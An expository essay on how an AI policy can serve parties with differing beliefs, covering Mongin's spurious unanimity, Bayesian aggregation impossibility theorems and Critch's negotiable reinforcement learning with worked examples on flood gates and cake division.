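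Some proposals go further than Mongin and restrict agreements based on differing beliefs. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl suggested an agency that would approve a financial product only if people were likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling. Duffie, responding to them, doubts that regulators could tell insurance from gambling. In a standard model, a trader with an unusual forecast behaves exactly like one who shares the common forecast but wants to offload an existing risk. Traders' motives would be even harder to work out on an anonymous exchange.

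Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, argue that even a regulator who knew everyone's beliefs would struggle to be consistent. In their examples, people bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two in three, and Bill thinks it is one in three. Each will have a dollar whatever happens, and they want to bet it against each other. Cai shares Ann's belief but will have $2 if the price is high and only 10 cents if it is low. Djal shares Bill's belief and is in the opposite position to Cai. Ann could insure Cai, and Bill could insure Djal. A regulator should presumably allow both trades to happen side by side, since each is between people with the same belief.

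However, the four people end up with exactly the same money as if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal had insured each other. Crès and Tvede also require that if the regulator allows two unrelated trades together, it allows either one alone, so it must allow the bet between Ann and Bill. They prove that the only policy satisfying all their requirements is to permit every trade that all the traders expect to benefit from.

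The last requirement is the most doubtful. The regulator allowed the four-person arrangement because it could be explained entirely as insurance, and that explanation fails once Cai and Djal are gone. A regulator can reject the requirement for this reason, but then has to ban a bet that would be allowed as part of a larger package. Together with the difficulty of identifying motives, this makes a good case against banning speculation in large markets. It is less of a problem for a single AI policy negotiated by a few known parties, who can be asked for their reasons. But they may not answer truthfully if they know a conflict of beliefs will count against them.

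### Letting the towns decide

Duffie's more basic objection is about consent. Suppose two investors want to bet with each other, both know that only their differing beliefs make the bet attractive, and nobody else is affected. He sees no convincing reason to stop them. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ban spuriously unanimous agreements, but neither Mongin's argument nor the duel example leads to a ban. Under both, the parties may go ahead, but their agreement doesn't show that the plan is good.

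The distinction matters less when someone else has to carry out the plan. The international organisation has to pay for the bridge and the designer has to build the controller, so each needs its own reason to act, which the towns' decision can provide. Mongin allows that unanimous decisions have a democratic authority that spurious unanimity complicates but doesn't destroy. If the designer works for the towns, she can therefore build the controller on their instructions even if she thinks it is a mistake. If she is instead a funder choosing between projects, their agreement gives her much less reason to pick this one.

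The towns also differ from Duffie's investors because each signs on behalf of its residents. Some of East's residents may share West's view of the river, and its children have no view. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve used children as the patients in their example to set aside the claim that respecting people's autonomy requires maximising their expected utility. That claim is strongest for adults who risk their own property, and weaker for a council that takes the risk for everyone on the east bank.

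Whether or not she decides to build it, the designer can tell each town why the other is willing to sign. This doesn't override anyone's beliefs, and a town that learns how confident its neighbour is may want to re-examine the river.

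## Why can no single belief and single utility respect every unanimous choice?

Mongin's argument means that the designer need not share a preference that the towns hold for opposite reasons. If she still wanted to respect every preference the towns share, she would need one probability for state X and one utility for each outcome that together give a policy the higher expected utility whenever both towns prefer it. Harsanyi's observer can do this because everyone uses the same probabilities. When beliefs differ, it is generally impossible unless the designer ignores some of the parties.

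### Two towns and one probability

Suppose the AI can also choose which bank floods by spinning a wheel whose odds both towns accept. Under each of two settings, one town loses 10 on average and the other loses nothing.

| Outcome | Worth to West | Worth to East |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel that hurts West (floods east bank 1/3 of the time, west bank 2/3) | −10 | 0 |
| Wheel that hurts East (floods east bank 2/3 of the time, west bank 1/3) | 0 | −10 |

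Suppose the AI will follow one of two plans: use the wheel that hurts West every time the river is in state Y, or use it one time in four when the river is in state X. West gives Y a probability of 0.2, so it expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 under the first plan and 0.8 × ¼ × 10 = 2 under the second. West is therefore indifferent between the plans, and so is East, which loses nothing under either. By the Pareto principle for unanimous indifference, the designer must be indifferent too. If she cares at all about West's losses, she must then consider X four times as likely as Y, so her probability for X must be 0.8.

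The same reasoning with the wheel that hurts East shows that if she cares at all about East's losses, her probability for X must be 0.2. She has only one probability for X, so she has to ignore one of the towns.

### The general proof

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, give a short proof for any number of parties and states. Let the group have a belief p₀ and a utility u₀. Everyone values a spin of the wheel between two policies at the average of what the policies are worth, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to whole policies. The group's expected utility is then a sum of the parties' expected utilities, with weights w₁, …, wₙ, plus a constant. Now vary the outcome x that a policy leads to in one state s, and leave the other states alone. For every s and x, the sum implies

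p₀(s)u₀(x) = w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x) + c(s)

where c(s) doesn't depend on x. Each party's probabilities add up to 1, so adding these equations over all the states gives

u₀(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

This is Harsanyi's sum again. Multiply it by p₀(s), subtract the earlier equation, and compare two outcomes x and y so that the constants drop out:

w₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)][u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + wₙ[p₀(s) − pₙ(s)][uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)] = 0

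The last step requires the utilities to be *independent*, meaning that for each party there are two outcomes, possibly involving wheels, between which only that party has a preference. If x and y are such a pair for party i, every other party's term is zero, so wᵢ[p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)] = 0 in every state. Party i therefore either has zero weight or has exactly the group's belief.

The designer can still give weight to several parties if they share the same beliefs. If a third town also gave X a probability of 0.8, she could weigh its interests alongside West's. But if it gave X a probability of 0.79, she would have to ignore either that town or West, even though they nearly agree about the river.

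### When the proof does not apply

The towns' utilities are independent because only West cares about the difference between manual control and the wheel that hurts West, and only East cares about the difference between manual control and the wheel that hurts East. Without manual control, the AI would always have to flood one bank or the other, so East's utility would always be −10 minus West's, and nothing could matter to one town alone. The designer could then adopt West's utilities, give X a probability of about 0.87, and never oppose a choice both towns agreed on. This would hardly satisfy East, whose only influence would be to make the designer more confident in X than West is.

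More attractive exceptions exist with three parties. Suppose that both towns give X a probability of 0.8, and that a county government, whose utility is the sum of theirs, gives it 0.2. If the designer weights all three equally and gives X a probability of 0.5, she never goes against a choice they all agree on. This works because the county has no concerns beyond those of the towns. An AI policy with many possible outcomes will usually affect something that only one party cares about, such as a fee that it alone must pay, so it is reasonable in most negotiations to assume that the parties' utilities are independent.

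### How the original theorems differ

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied procedures that combine the parties' beliefs into a group belief and, separately, their values into group values. They required that the group adopt any belief all the parties share and that its decisions be Pareto-optimal. Only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs meet these conditions.

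Dropping the assumption of separate procedures, so that the group's belief can depend partly on what the parties want, does not solve the problem. Mongin showed this in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) by taking one fixed set of parties and asking only whether some group belief and utility would respect their unanimous preferences, however the group arrived at them. He used Savage's framework, which doesn't require anyone to accept the odds of any wheel. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, he later proved the same results with agreed odds, which make the algebra simpler, and credited Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish with a two-party version from 1989.

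The conclusion also depends on the form of the Pareto principle. With two parties who have different beliefs and independent utilities, Mongin found that:

- if the group must respect only unanimous indifference, its ranking must be that of one party or the exact reverse of it;
- if it must also respect unanimous preferences, it must adopt one party's belief and utility;
- if it must also side with any party who has a preference when nobody else objects, no ranking will do.

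Even a dictatorship fails the last requirement. If the designer followed only West, who is indifferent between manual control and the wheel that hurts East, the designer would be indifferent too, although East prefers manual control.

Baccelli and Pivato point out that the 1995 result also casts doubt on economists' routine use of the ex ante Pareto principle to judge institutions such as financial markets. More immediately, the towns' designer has to give up either one of the theorem's assumptions or one of the towns.

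### Can the group avoid expected utility?

She might drop the assumption that the group maximises expected utility. This seems promising, because a group is not a person and perhaps need not be rational in the same way. Mongin was unconvinced, since the "group" here is usually someone who has to form a judgement, like an insurer summarising several experts' advice. It is hard to see why she should require the experts to maximise expected utility if she doesn't do so herself.

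Abandoning expected utility doesn't help much. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, examined a wide class of decision rules that includes many of the alternatives, and found that consistent aggregation was possible only if the parties and the decision-maker all maximised expected utility and shared the same beliefs. Some of these alternatives describe people who dislike betting on unknown odds. Danan and colleagues report that, for such people, different tastes can make aggregation impossible even when their beliefs are identical.

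Danan and colleagues explored a more promising option, letting beliefs be imprecise. In their model, a party has a range of probabilities and prefers one policy to another only if that policy is better for every probability in the range. Otherwise it has no settled preference. Suppose France thinks a climate policy has a 10–50% chance of leading to 4°C of warming, and Britain thinks the chance is 40–60%. The European Commission can respect both governments' settled preferences as long as it uses only probabilities from 40% to 50%, where the ranges overlap. But if France's range were 10–30%, the ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight.

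Overlapping ranges help because they rule out the awkward agreements. West has a settled preference for the AI controller only if its whole range lies above two-thirds, and East only if its whole range lies below one-third. If the ranges overlap, at least one town has no such preference, so the designer has no unanimous choice to respect. But the group must then leave some policies unranked and needs another rule for choosing between them, such as picking the one with the best worst case. The designer also cannot use a range to mediate between parties with precise beliefs. If West's probability is exactly 0.8 and East's is exactly 0.2, the proof still applies, and she must use one town's probability.

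### A small disagreement is enough

A range describes a belief crudely, because it treats every probability inside it as equally plausible and excludes every probability outside it. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows degrees of plausibility. Each party assigns a penalty to every possible belief, which is zero for the most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. The party weakly prefers one policy to another if, under every belief, the first policy's expected utility plus the penalty for that belief is at least as high as the second's expected utility. An implausible belief therefore blocks a preference only if the first policy would do much worse than the second under it. A range is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside and infinite outside.

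This flexibility makes compromise harder. Nakamura proved that if utilities are independent and the group respects the Pareto principle, the group's utility is again a weighted sum. The group's penalty for any belief must also be at least as large as each party's penalty multiplied by that party's weight. The group's penalty must be zero for some belief, because otherwise the group might judge a policy no worse than one that is slightly better in every state. Every party with positive weight must then also have zero penalty for that belief. The group can therefore give weight to all the parties only if they share a most plausible belief.

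Suppose West's penalty for giving X a probability of q is 100(q − 0.52)², and East's is 100(q − 0.48)². Each town considers the other's best guess nearly as plausible as its own, giving it a penalty of only 0.16 on a scale where a flood is a loss of 20. If both towns have a weight of 1, the group's penalty has a minimum of 0.04, at q = 0.5. Other positive weights change that minimum but can't bring it to zero. To get it to zero, the designer must ignore one of the towns, even though they hardly disagree.

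The theorem rules out only perfect respect for unanimity, so the impossibility is a serious practical problem when beliefs are far apart but a minor one when they are close. Suppose the towns have precise beliefs of 0.52 and 0.48, and the designer uses 0.5 and gives both towns weight. Utilities run from −20 to 10, so switching from a town's belief to hers changes the difference between any two policies by at most 0.02 × 60 = 1.2. She can therefore oppose both towns only when at least one of them expects to gain 1.2 or less. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, the bound is 18, and she does oppose the AI controller, which each town values at 4.

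A drawback of Nakamura's model is that a group with graded beliefs may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. He considers this a reasonable way to account for gradual plausibility, but accepts that others may not. If such preferences are ruled out, the group's belief becomes a range again, and every probability in the range must be among the most plausible for every party with weight. He leaves open whether a weaker Pareto principle would help when beliefs are graded.

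### Weakening the Pareto principle

When beliefs are precise, weaker unanimity principles can make a single group belief and utility possible again. For example, Gilboa and colleagues require the group to respect unanimity only about policies whose outcomes depend on events to which all the parties assign the same probability.

Mongin also leans towards weakening the principle, partly because of a problem that arises even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose the riverbed has five equally likely configurations, and X holds in all of them except configuration 3. West's survey narrows the possibilities to 1, 2 or 3, and East's to 3, 4 or 5. Each town therefore gives X a probability of two-thirds. Anyone who has seen both surveys knows that the configuration is 3 and that X is false, so it would be absurd for them to accept the towns' shared opinion just because it is unanimous.

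He also relies on the distinction between values and facts, but he calls his preference for the ex post principle highly qualified. That principle involves factual judgements too. For instance, people consider a hole in the ozone layer a bad outcome because of what they believe about its effects.

The ex post approach is also harder to apply because the designer must know the parties' beliefs and utilities separately, whereas the ex ante principle requires only their rankings of policies.

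The weaker principle can also make the designer overrule a party on matters that concern it alone. Suppose she gives X a probability of 0.5. West would rather face its wheel every time the river is in Y than half the times it is in X, because it expects to lose 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. By her probabilities, the expected losses are 5 and 2.5, so she would choose the opposite, even though East doesn't care. The parties aren't agreeing for opposite reasons here, so spurious unanimity can't fully explain the theorem. Nakamura's result follows if the group respects unanimity about outcomes that are certain and defers to each party about matters relevant only to that party. A designer who wants a single belief must therefore be willing to override parties even about their own affairs.

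### Letting utility depend on the state

The remaining way out keeps the full Pareto principle. The designer can simply add up the towns' expected utilities, using each town's own probabilities. She then scores each outcome in each state by adding West's probability times West's utility to East's probability times East's utility:

| Outcome | Score in state X | Score in state Y |
|---|---|---|
| East bank floods | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14 |
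| West bank floods | 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 10 = −14 | 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 10 = 4 |
| Manual control | 0 | 0 |

The AI controller's total is again 8, so it ranks above manual control. This ranking respects every unanimous preference, but no single belief and utility could produce it. A flood on the east bank is better than manual control in X and worse in Y, although neither town thinks the harm of a flood depends on the state.

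The group also has no definite belief, because its scores, like East's choices, fit more than one combination of belief and utility. Mongin wrote that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". He then tried to recover definite beliefs with a method from Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, which also asks each party how it would choose if it held some given probabilities. The impossibility returned, but only within sets of states where the parties' utilities are independent. Within any such set, the group must adopt one party's view of how likely the states are relative to each other.

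However, an AI doesn't need a belief of its own to follow a policy. A developer could train it to maximise the towns' weighted sum directly. It would then count West's utilities four times as heavily as East's in state X, and East's four times as heavily as West's in state Y.

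## What does a Pareto-optimal AI policy do when beliefs differ?

An AI that maximises the towns' weighted sum will usually learn something about the river before it acts, and it may act many times. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that, to be Pareto-optimal, such an AI must give a party's interests more priority whenever that party's beliefs predicted its observations better than the other party's did. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) shortened the proof in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and tried the idea on a simulated robot.

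Andrew Critch, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and UC Berkeley, had a practical reason to care about Pareto optimality. Two countries that can't agree on a shared AI may race to build their own. Each will compare the shared AI with what it could get alone, its *best alternative to a negotiated agreement* (BATNA), and neither knows the other's BATNA exactly. If a plan could be improved for one party without making the other worse off, leaving it unimproved may needlessly push that party to walk away.

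### One model for each party

Critch describes each party's outlook as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of acting without seeing everything. At each step, the AI receives an observation that depends on the world's current situation, then chooses an action that affects the next situation. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the current one and the action. For the flood gates, the situation could include the water level, the position of each gate and whether the river is in state X or Y. An observation could be a gauge reading, and an action could be opening a gate.

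A party's POMDP contains its probabilities for the starting situation, for what the AI will observe in each situation and for how each action will change things. It also contains the party's utility for every possible sequence of situations. Given a policy π, party j's probability for a complete history of situations s, observations o and actions a is

Pⱼ(s₁) × the product, over every step i, of Pⱼ(oᵢ | sᵢ) × π(aᵢ | observations and actions so far) × Pⱼ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

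Only the factor containing π is the same for every party. The parties' models must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that each party can evaluate any policy the other proposes. The parties needn't agree on anything else, including which situations are possible. West could describe the riverbed with two states and East with nine.

Critch also assumes that the policy and the parties' beliefs are common knowledge. Each party has then had the chance to learn from the other's opinion and has decided not to change its beliefs any further, like the two towns if their probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2 after they share their evidence. This is a demanding assumption, and Critch has doubts about a similar one. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan (2020) asked him whether two people who keep disagreeing must be irrational, as Aumann's theorem seems to imply. Critch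 replied that people rarely have common knowledge of what they disagree about. Two people arguing about privacy may trace their dispute to a prediction about whether people will end up distressed, and then go home without checking that they mean the same thing by "distressed". In his experience, talking for longer always turns up some confusion or missing information. He was arguing against applying Aumann's theorem to real people, but the same doubt applies to his own theorem.

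### From Pareto optimality to a weighted sum

The proof starts by letting the AI choose at random between two policies before it acts, then follow the chosen one throughout. Each policy is a point whose horizontal coordinate is West's expected utility and whose vertical coordinate is East's, each calculated from that town's own beliefs. A random choice between two policies gives each town a weighted average of the two policies' expected utilities, so the AI can also reach every point on the line segment between them. The set of reachable points is therefore convex.

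The Pareto-optimal policies lie along the upper-right edge of this shape. For any point on that edge, one can lay a ruler against the shape so that it touches the point and the whole shape lies on one side. The slope of the ruler gives weights w₁ and w₂, which are not negative and add up to 1, such that the policy at that point maximises

w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]

Here E₁[U₁] is West's expected utility by West's beliefs, and E₂[U₂] is East's by East's. Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum is Pareto-optimal in Critch's sense, which requires only that no alternative is better for both parties. If both weights are positive, no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. If one weight is zero, the AI might harm the ignored party without benefiting the other.

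### A hidden coin toss

The sum can be rewritten as a problem for a single decision-maker. In this problem, a coin toss before the AI starts work lands on "West" with probability w₁ and "East" with probability w₂. If it lands on West, the river behaves as West's model predicts and the AI's goal is West's utility. If it lands on East, the river follows East's model and the goal is East's utility. Critch calls the result of the toss B, and the AI never sees it. A policy's expected utility in this POMDP is w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂], the same sum as before. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some choice of weights, it is the best policy for this POMDP.

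The best policy for a POMDP makes full use of what the AI's observations imply about anything it can't see, including B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is party j, after some observations and actions, is proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far, given the actions so far)

This is party j's current weight. At every step, the AI takes the action that maximises the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, using the current weights and each party's own updated beliefs. The theorem extends to any number of parties.

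Suppose that two parties start with equal weights and the AI makes three observations. One party gave each observation a probability of 0.6, and the other gave each 0.4. The products are 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, so the better predictor's weight is now 0.216 ÷ (0.216 + 0.064), or about 0.77. It was 0.6 after the first observation and 0.69 after the second, and it would be 0.98 after ten such observations. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 would have had the same effect. If both parties gave an observation the same probability, their weights don't change. If they always assign the same probabilities, the result is therefore Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

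A party gains influence over the policy only by predicting what the AI observes, given the AI's actions. It can therefore gain a lot of influence by being right about something that matters to nobody, but none by being right about a harm that no sensor records.

In the flood gates example, the weights move but then settle. The towns start with equal weights and a gauge that both think is right four times in five. West assigns probability 0.68 to a reading of X, and East assigns it 0.32.

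| | Before any reading | After one reading of X | After many readings of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| West's probability for X | 0.8 | 0.94 | nearly 1 |
| East's probability for X | 0.2 | 0.5 | nearly 1 |
| West's weight | 0.5 | 0.68 | nearly 0.8 |
| East's weight | 0.5 | 0.32 | nearly 0.2 |

Each town's belief changes, and so do their relative weights. West's weight stops at 0.8 because the towns disagree only about X. Once the gauge has settled that question, they expect the same readings, so neither can predict better than the other. The weight would keep rising towards 1 only if they continued to expect different readings.

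When the AI is sure the river is in X, releasing the water scores 4, as it did in the towns' weighted sum, so the AI releases it and floods the east bank. With weights fixed at 0.5, the release would score −5, and the AI would leave the gates under manual control, as it would in Y. Before anyone knows the state, each town values the AI with shifting weights at 4 and the AI with fixed weights at 0, so the fixed weights are not Pareto-optimal.

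### Cutting the cake

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. They disagree only about how the cake will look to the robot's camera. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it will look red and a 10% chance that it will look green, and Bob thinks the reverse.

Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 if the robot always cuts the cake in half.

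A robot with fixed weights can't follow the plan that both prefer. If Alice's weight is r, then whatever the cake's colour, giving her all of it scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore always gives the cake to Bob when r is below one-third, splits it when r is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives it to Alice when r is above two-thirds. At exactly one-third, splitting ties with giving everything to Bob, so the robot could let the colour break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half. The same is true of Bob at two-thirds. Every choice of r therefore leaves at least one of them expecting 20 or less.

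With weights that shift, a robot that starts at 0.5 each and sees red moves Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the robot sees green, the same calculation favours Bob. Other starting weights can lead to other plans:

| The robot's plan | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Alice's starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the cake to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 1/19 |
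| Split if red, Bob if green | 18 | 29 | from 1/19 to 2/11 |
| Alice if red, Bob if green | 27 | 27 | from 2/11 to 9/11 |
| Alice if red, split if green | 29 | 18 | from 9/11 to 18/19 |
| Always give the cake to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 18/19 |

The table omits always splitting the cake because both parties prefer the plan in the middle row. Any starting weight between about 0.18 and 0.82 produces that plan, so Alice and Bob would not change it by bargaining over weights within that range. A shift in weight also doesn't always change what the robot does. If half a cake were worth 28 instead of 20, the robot would split it whatever the colour, even though the weights would still jump to 0.9 and 0.1. It would also always split the cake if each party were only 60% confident, because the bet would then be worth only 18 to each.

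Critch compares the robot to a device for settling bets. Alice expects her weight to average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after the robot has looked, and Bob expects the same for his, so both accept the change in weights. The robot's policy isn't Pareto-optimal as long as there is another bet that both would accept and the robot could settle. The bet over the cake has the same drawback as the flood controller, because no single probability for red would lead both parties to prefer the bet to splitting the cake.

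The robot should therefore always check the colour before it cuts. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour, but a plan that depends on it is worth 27 to each of them instead of 20. An AI built this way has a reason to make observations just because the parties disagree about what it will find. In a river, some of those observations could be costly.

### Why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply

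The theorem that forced the towns' designer to ignore one town assumed that the group values an outcome equally in every state. The combined POMDP has a single belief and a single utility, but the utility depends on B. For example, Alice eating the whole cake is worth 30 if B is Alice and 0 if B is Bob. This dependence lets the policy respect every preference that both parties share.

B isn't a fact about the cake, the camera or the river. Neither party believes that anyone tossed a coin, and the probability that B is Alice depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If Alice's utilities were 60, 40 and 0 instead of 30, 20 and 0, and her starting weight were one-third instead of one-half, the robot would act the same in every case, but after seeing red, that probability would be 0.82 instead of 0.9. Neither number gives any information about how the camera works.

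How much the weights shift also depends on how one describes the parties. East's choices also fit a description in which it shares West's beliefs but has different utilities. The towns then expect the same observations, so their weights never change. The AI still acts the same way, because East affects the weighted sum only through the products of its probabilities and utilities, which are the same under both descriptions. A developer could therefore find a Pareto-optimal policy without separating what East believes from what it wants, but she would need to separate them to say whether the AI was rewarding good predictions.

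Critch offers a more speculative interpretation, in which B stands for the right answer to a moral question. On this view, the AI is uncertain whose utility it ought to pursue and learns the answer by watching the world. He calls this a bit unnatural because it invents a link between how things are and how they ought to be. But he suggests that if people sometimes act roughly like this, a shift in their priorities might feel to them like discovering a moral truth.

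### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the method in FrozenLake, a small simulated grid that a robot crosses to reach one of two kinds of goal square. Party 1 wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 chance of taking the robot to a neighbouring square it didn't choose. The robot always knows where it is, so only B is hidden from it. Desai and colleagues computed its policy with point-based value iteration, an approximate planning method that works from a sample of possible weights, here 331.

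In one run, the ice was not slippery. The robot first headed for goal 2. Party 1 gave each successful move a probability of 1 and party 2 gave it 0.8, so each one multiplied the ratio of party 1's weight to party 2's by 1.25. By frame 9, the robot had made eight successful moves, which multiplied the ratio by 1.25⁸, or about 6. If the parties had started with equal weights, party 1's weight would have been about 0.86 at that point. The robot then turned and went to goal 1.

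In the other run, the ice was slippery and the robot slipped on its first move. Party 1 had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have raised it. The robot went to goal 2. If party 1 had assigned slipping a 1% chance, its odds would have fallen to a twentieth of what they were, and a long series of successful moves could have restored them.

Desai and colleagues also asked whether a losing party would want to end the cooperation. At each point along the two paths, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the losing party's own model and averaged the results. On the non-slippery ice, party 2 expected to do well until frame 9, when its estimate began to fall sharply as the robot turned. Party 2 was probably optimistic because it regarded the eight successes as luck and expected a slip soon, which would have given it all the weight.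 On the slippery ice, party 1 knew after the first move that the robot would never reach goal 1.

A losing party cannot solve this by asking to renegotiate, because the robot's remaining plan still maximises the weighted sum. As long as both parties have some weight, no change could look better to both. The losing party would have to either pull out or persuade the winner to accept a worse deal.

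This is early evidence on a very small scale. The researchers wrote the beliefs themselves and reported one path for each kind of ice. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), one referee wanted tests in other settings, including partially observable ones. Another pointed out that the robot was planning and not doing reinforcement learning, since it received both models in advance instead of learning from rewards. The experiment confirms that the method can be computed and behaves as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't show whether real people would accept such a policy or stick to it.

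### Choosing the starting weights

Critch lists six limitations, and two of them concern the bargain over the starting weights. Always giving the cake to Alice is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would be unlikely to agree to it. A workable deal also has to give each party more than it expects to get without one (its BATNA). If Alice could get 20 elsewhere, she would reject the first two plans in the table.

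Agreeing on the weights doesn't always determine what each party can expect. If Alice's starting weight is exactly 2/11, the robot scores two plans equally, one worth 18 to her and one worth 27. It could choose either or pick one at random. If her BATNA is 20, she needs the agreement to specify the plan as well as the weight. Critch suggests adjusting the parties' utilities very slightly so that the edge of the reachable set becomes curved and each choice of weights determines a single point.

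Another of the conference's referees raised a more basic objection, doubting that human parties would insist on Pareto optimality here. People often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. Both parties value the middle plan in the table at 27, which makes it seem fair at first, but one of them always ends up with no cake and could easily wish they had agreed to split it.

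### When one party knows more

Another, more serious limitation, which Critch calls *information trade*, is that the rule can reward someone for hiding evidence when the parties' beliefs are not common knowledge. Suppose Bob has privately tested the camera, and his 90% for green reflects what he saw. If Alice knew this, she would also put the chance of red at 10%, and the bet she valued at 27 would be worth only 3 to her. If she doesn't know, she will accept the bet, and the robot will probably see green, raise Bob's weight to 0.9 and give him the cake.

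Bob has no reason to tell her for nothing. If they both held his beliefs and had equal weights, the robot would split the cake, and he would get 20 instead of the 27 he expects from the bet. But he might tell her in exchange for more influence over the robot. Suppose they agree that the robot will give him the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise split it. He would expect 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27, as before, and Alice would expect 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is twice what the bet was worth to her given the evidence.

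But Alice must accept this before she sees the evidence, while she still values the bet at 27. If Bob shows her the evidence first, she can refuse to give anything in return. His offer also gives her information, as in Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, because she can infer that he knows something worth trading. Critch has no procedure for such exchanges. He mentions an approach in which each party states what it would believe given each belief the other might hold, and they then look for a pair of beliefs that neither would change. However, there may be several such pairs, and then it is unclear which to choose.

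A developer with unpublished test results could predict the AI's observations better than a regulator could. A policy based on both parties' current beliefs would therefore give the developer more and more influence.

### Finding out what the parties believe

The theorem also takes each party's beliefs and utilities as given, but in practice an AI would have to learn them. For utilities, Critch points to *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's utility but only the person knows what it is, so the person has a reason to teach the robot. He thinks an AI should probably learn the parties' beliefs as well. Another referee noted that people may be unable to give precise probabilities.

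People may also misreport their beliefs. The same referee thought the rule would largely prevent this, because a party gains influence when its model explains the observations well. Critch was less optimistic and listed honest reporting as an unsolved problem.

The cake example supports Critch. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and takes both parties at their word. Alice thinks red has a probability of 0.9 but claims to think it is 0.5. If the robot sees red, her weight rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, and she still gets the whole cake. If it sees green, her weight falls only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, which is just over one-third, so the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, which is less than he would get if the robot always split the cake. Alice gains by pretending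 to be less confident because she now gets half the cake when she is wrong and still gets all of it when she is right. A party can also exaggerate its BATNA to get a higher starting weight.

### Parties who think, and an AI inside the world

The limitation Critch ranked as hardest is that the POMDP treats the AI as separate from its environment, which is inappropriate if others can copy or simulate the AI. Someone who can run a copy might work out which threats the AI would give in to, so the parties could unknowingly agree on a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

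The model also treats the parties as ideal Bayesians, but real people change their minds by thinking as well as by observing. Critch told Filan that this was a major shortcoming and that the theorem does not address it well. A person might decide after more reflection that her prior was a mistake, but the AI would keep adjusting her weight according to the probabilities she gave when she signed. The parties could agree to let her revise them, but then she could wait until she knew what the AI had observed and claim to have expected it all along.

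Little technical work seems to have built directly on the theorem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, includes the problem of forming plans that people can carry out together when discussion fails to resolve their disagreements. ARCHES also identifies a risk in solving this problem. If people no longer have to settle their disagreements to get things done, they may lose the incentive to seek the truth, and their beliefs may become less accurate.

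A similar shift in priorities arises when parties differ in patience. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) studies this case. Suppose one party discounts the future by 10% per step and another by 1%, and they start with equal weights. After ten steps, the first party's utilities count for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the second's for 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The impatient party now has less than half the weight of the other, even though they agree about all the facts. An AI that serves them both must therefore keep track of how much time has passed as well as the current situation.

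Critch's theorem describes what Pareto optimality requires when beliefs differ. He does not present it as a recommendation, and he told Filan that he expected many bad outcomes from an AI that behaved this way.

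## Should the party that predicts better gain more influence?

Under Critch's rule, the AI multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to whatever the AI has just observed. The multiplications compound, so a party that forecasts modestly better can soon gain nearly all the control.

### How fast the weights move

Suppose the AI checks every hour whether the river has risen or fallen. West gives a rise a probability of 0.6 and East gives it 0.4, whatever the earlier readings were. Each rise multiplies the ratio of West's weight to East's by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each fall divides it by 1.5. If West is right, about 60 of the first 100 readings will be rises and 40 falls. Together they will multiply the ratio by about 1.5²⁰, so if the towns started with equal weight, West will have about 3,300 times East's weight after little more than four days.

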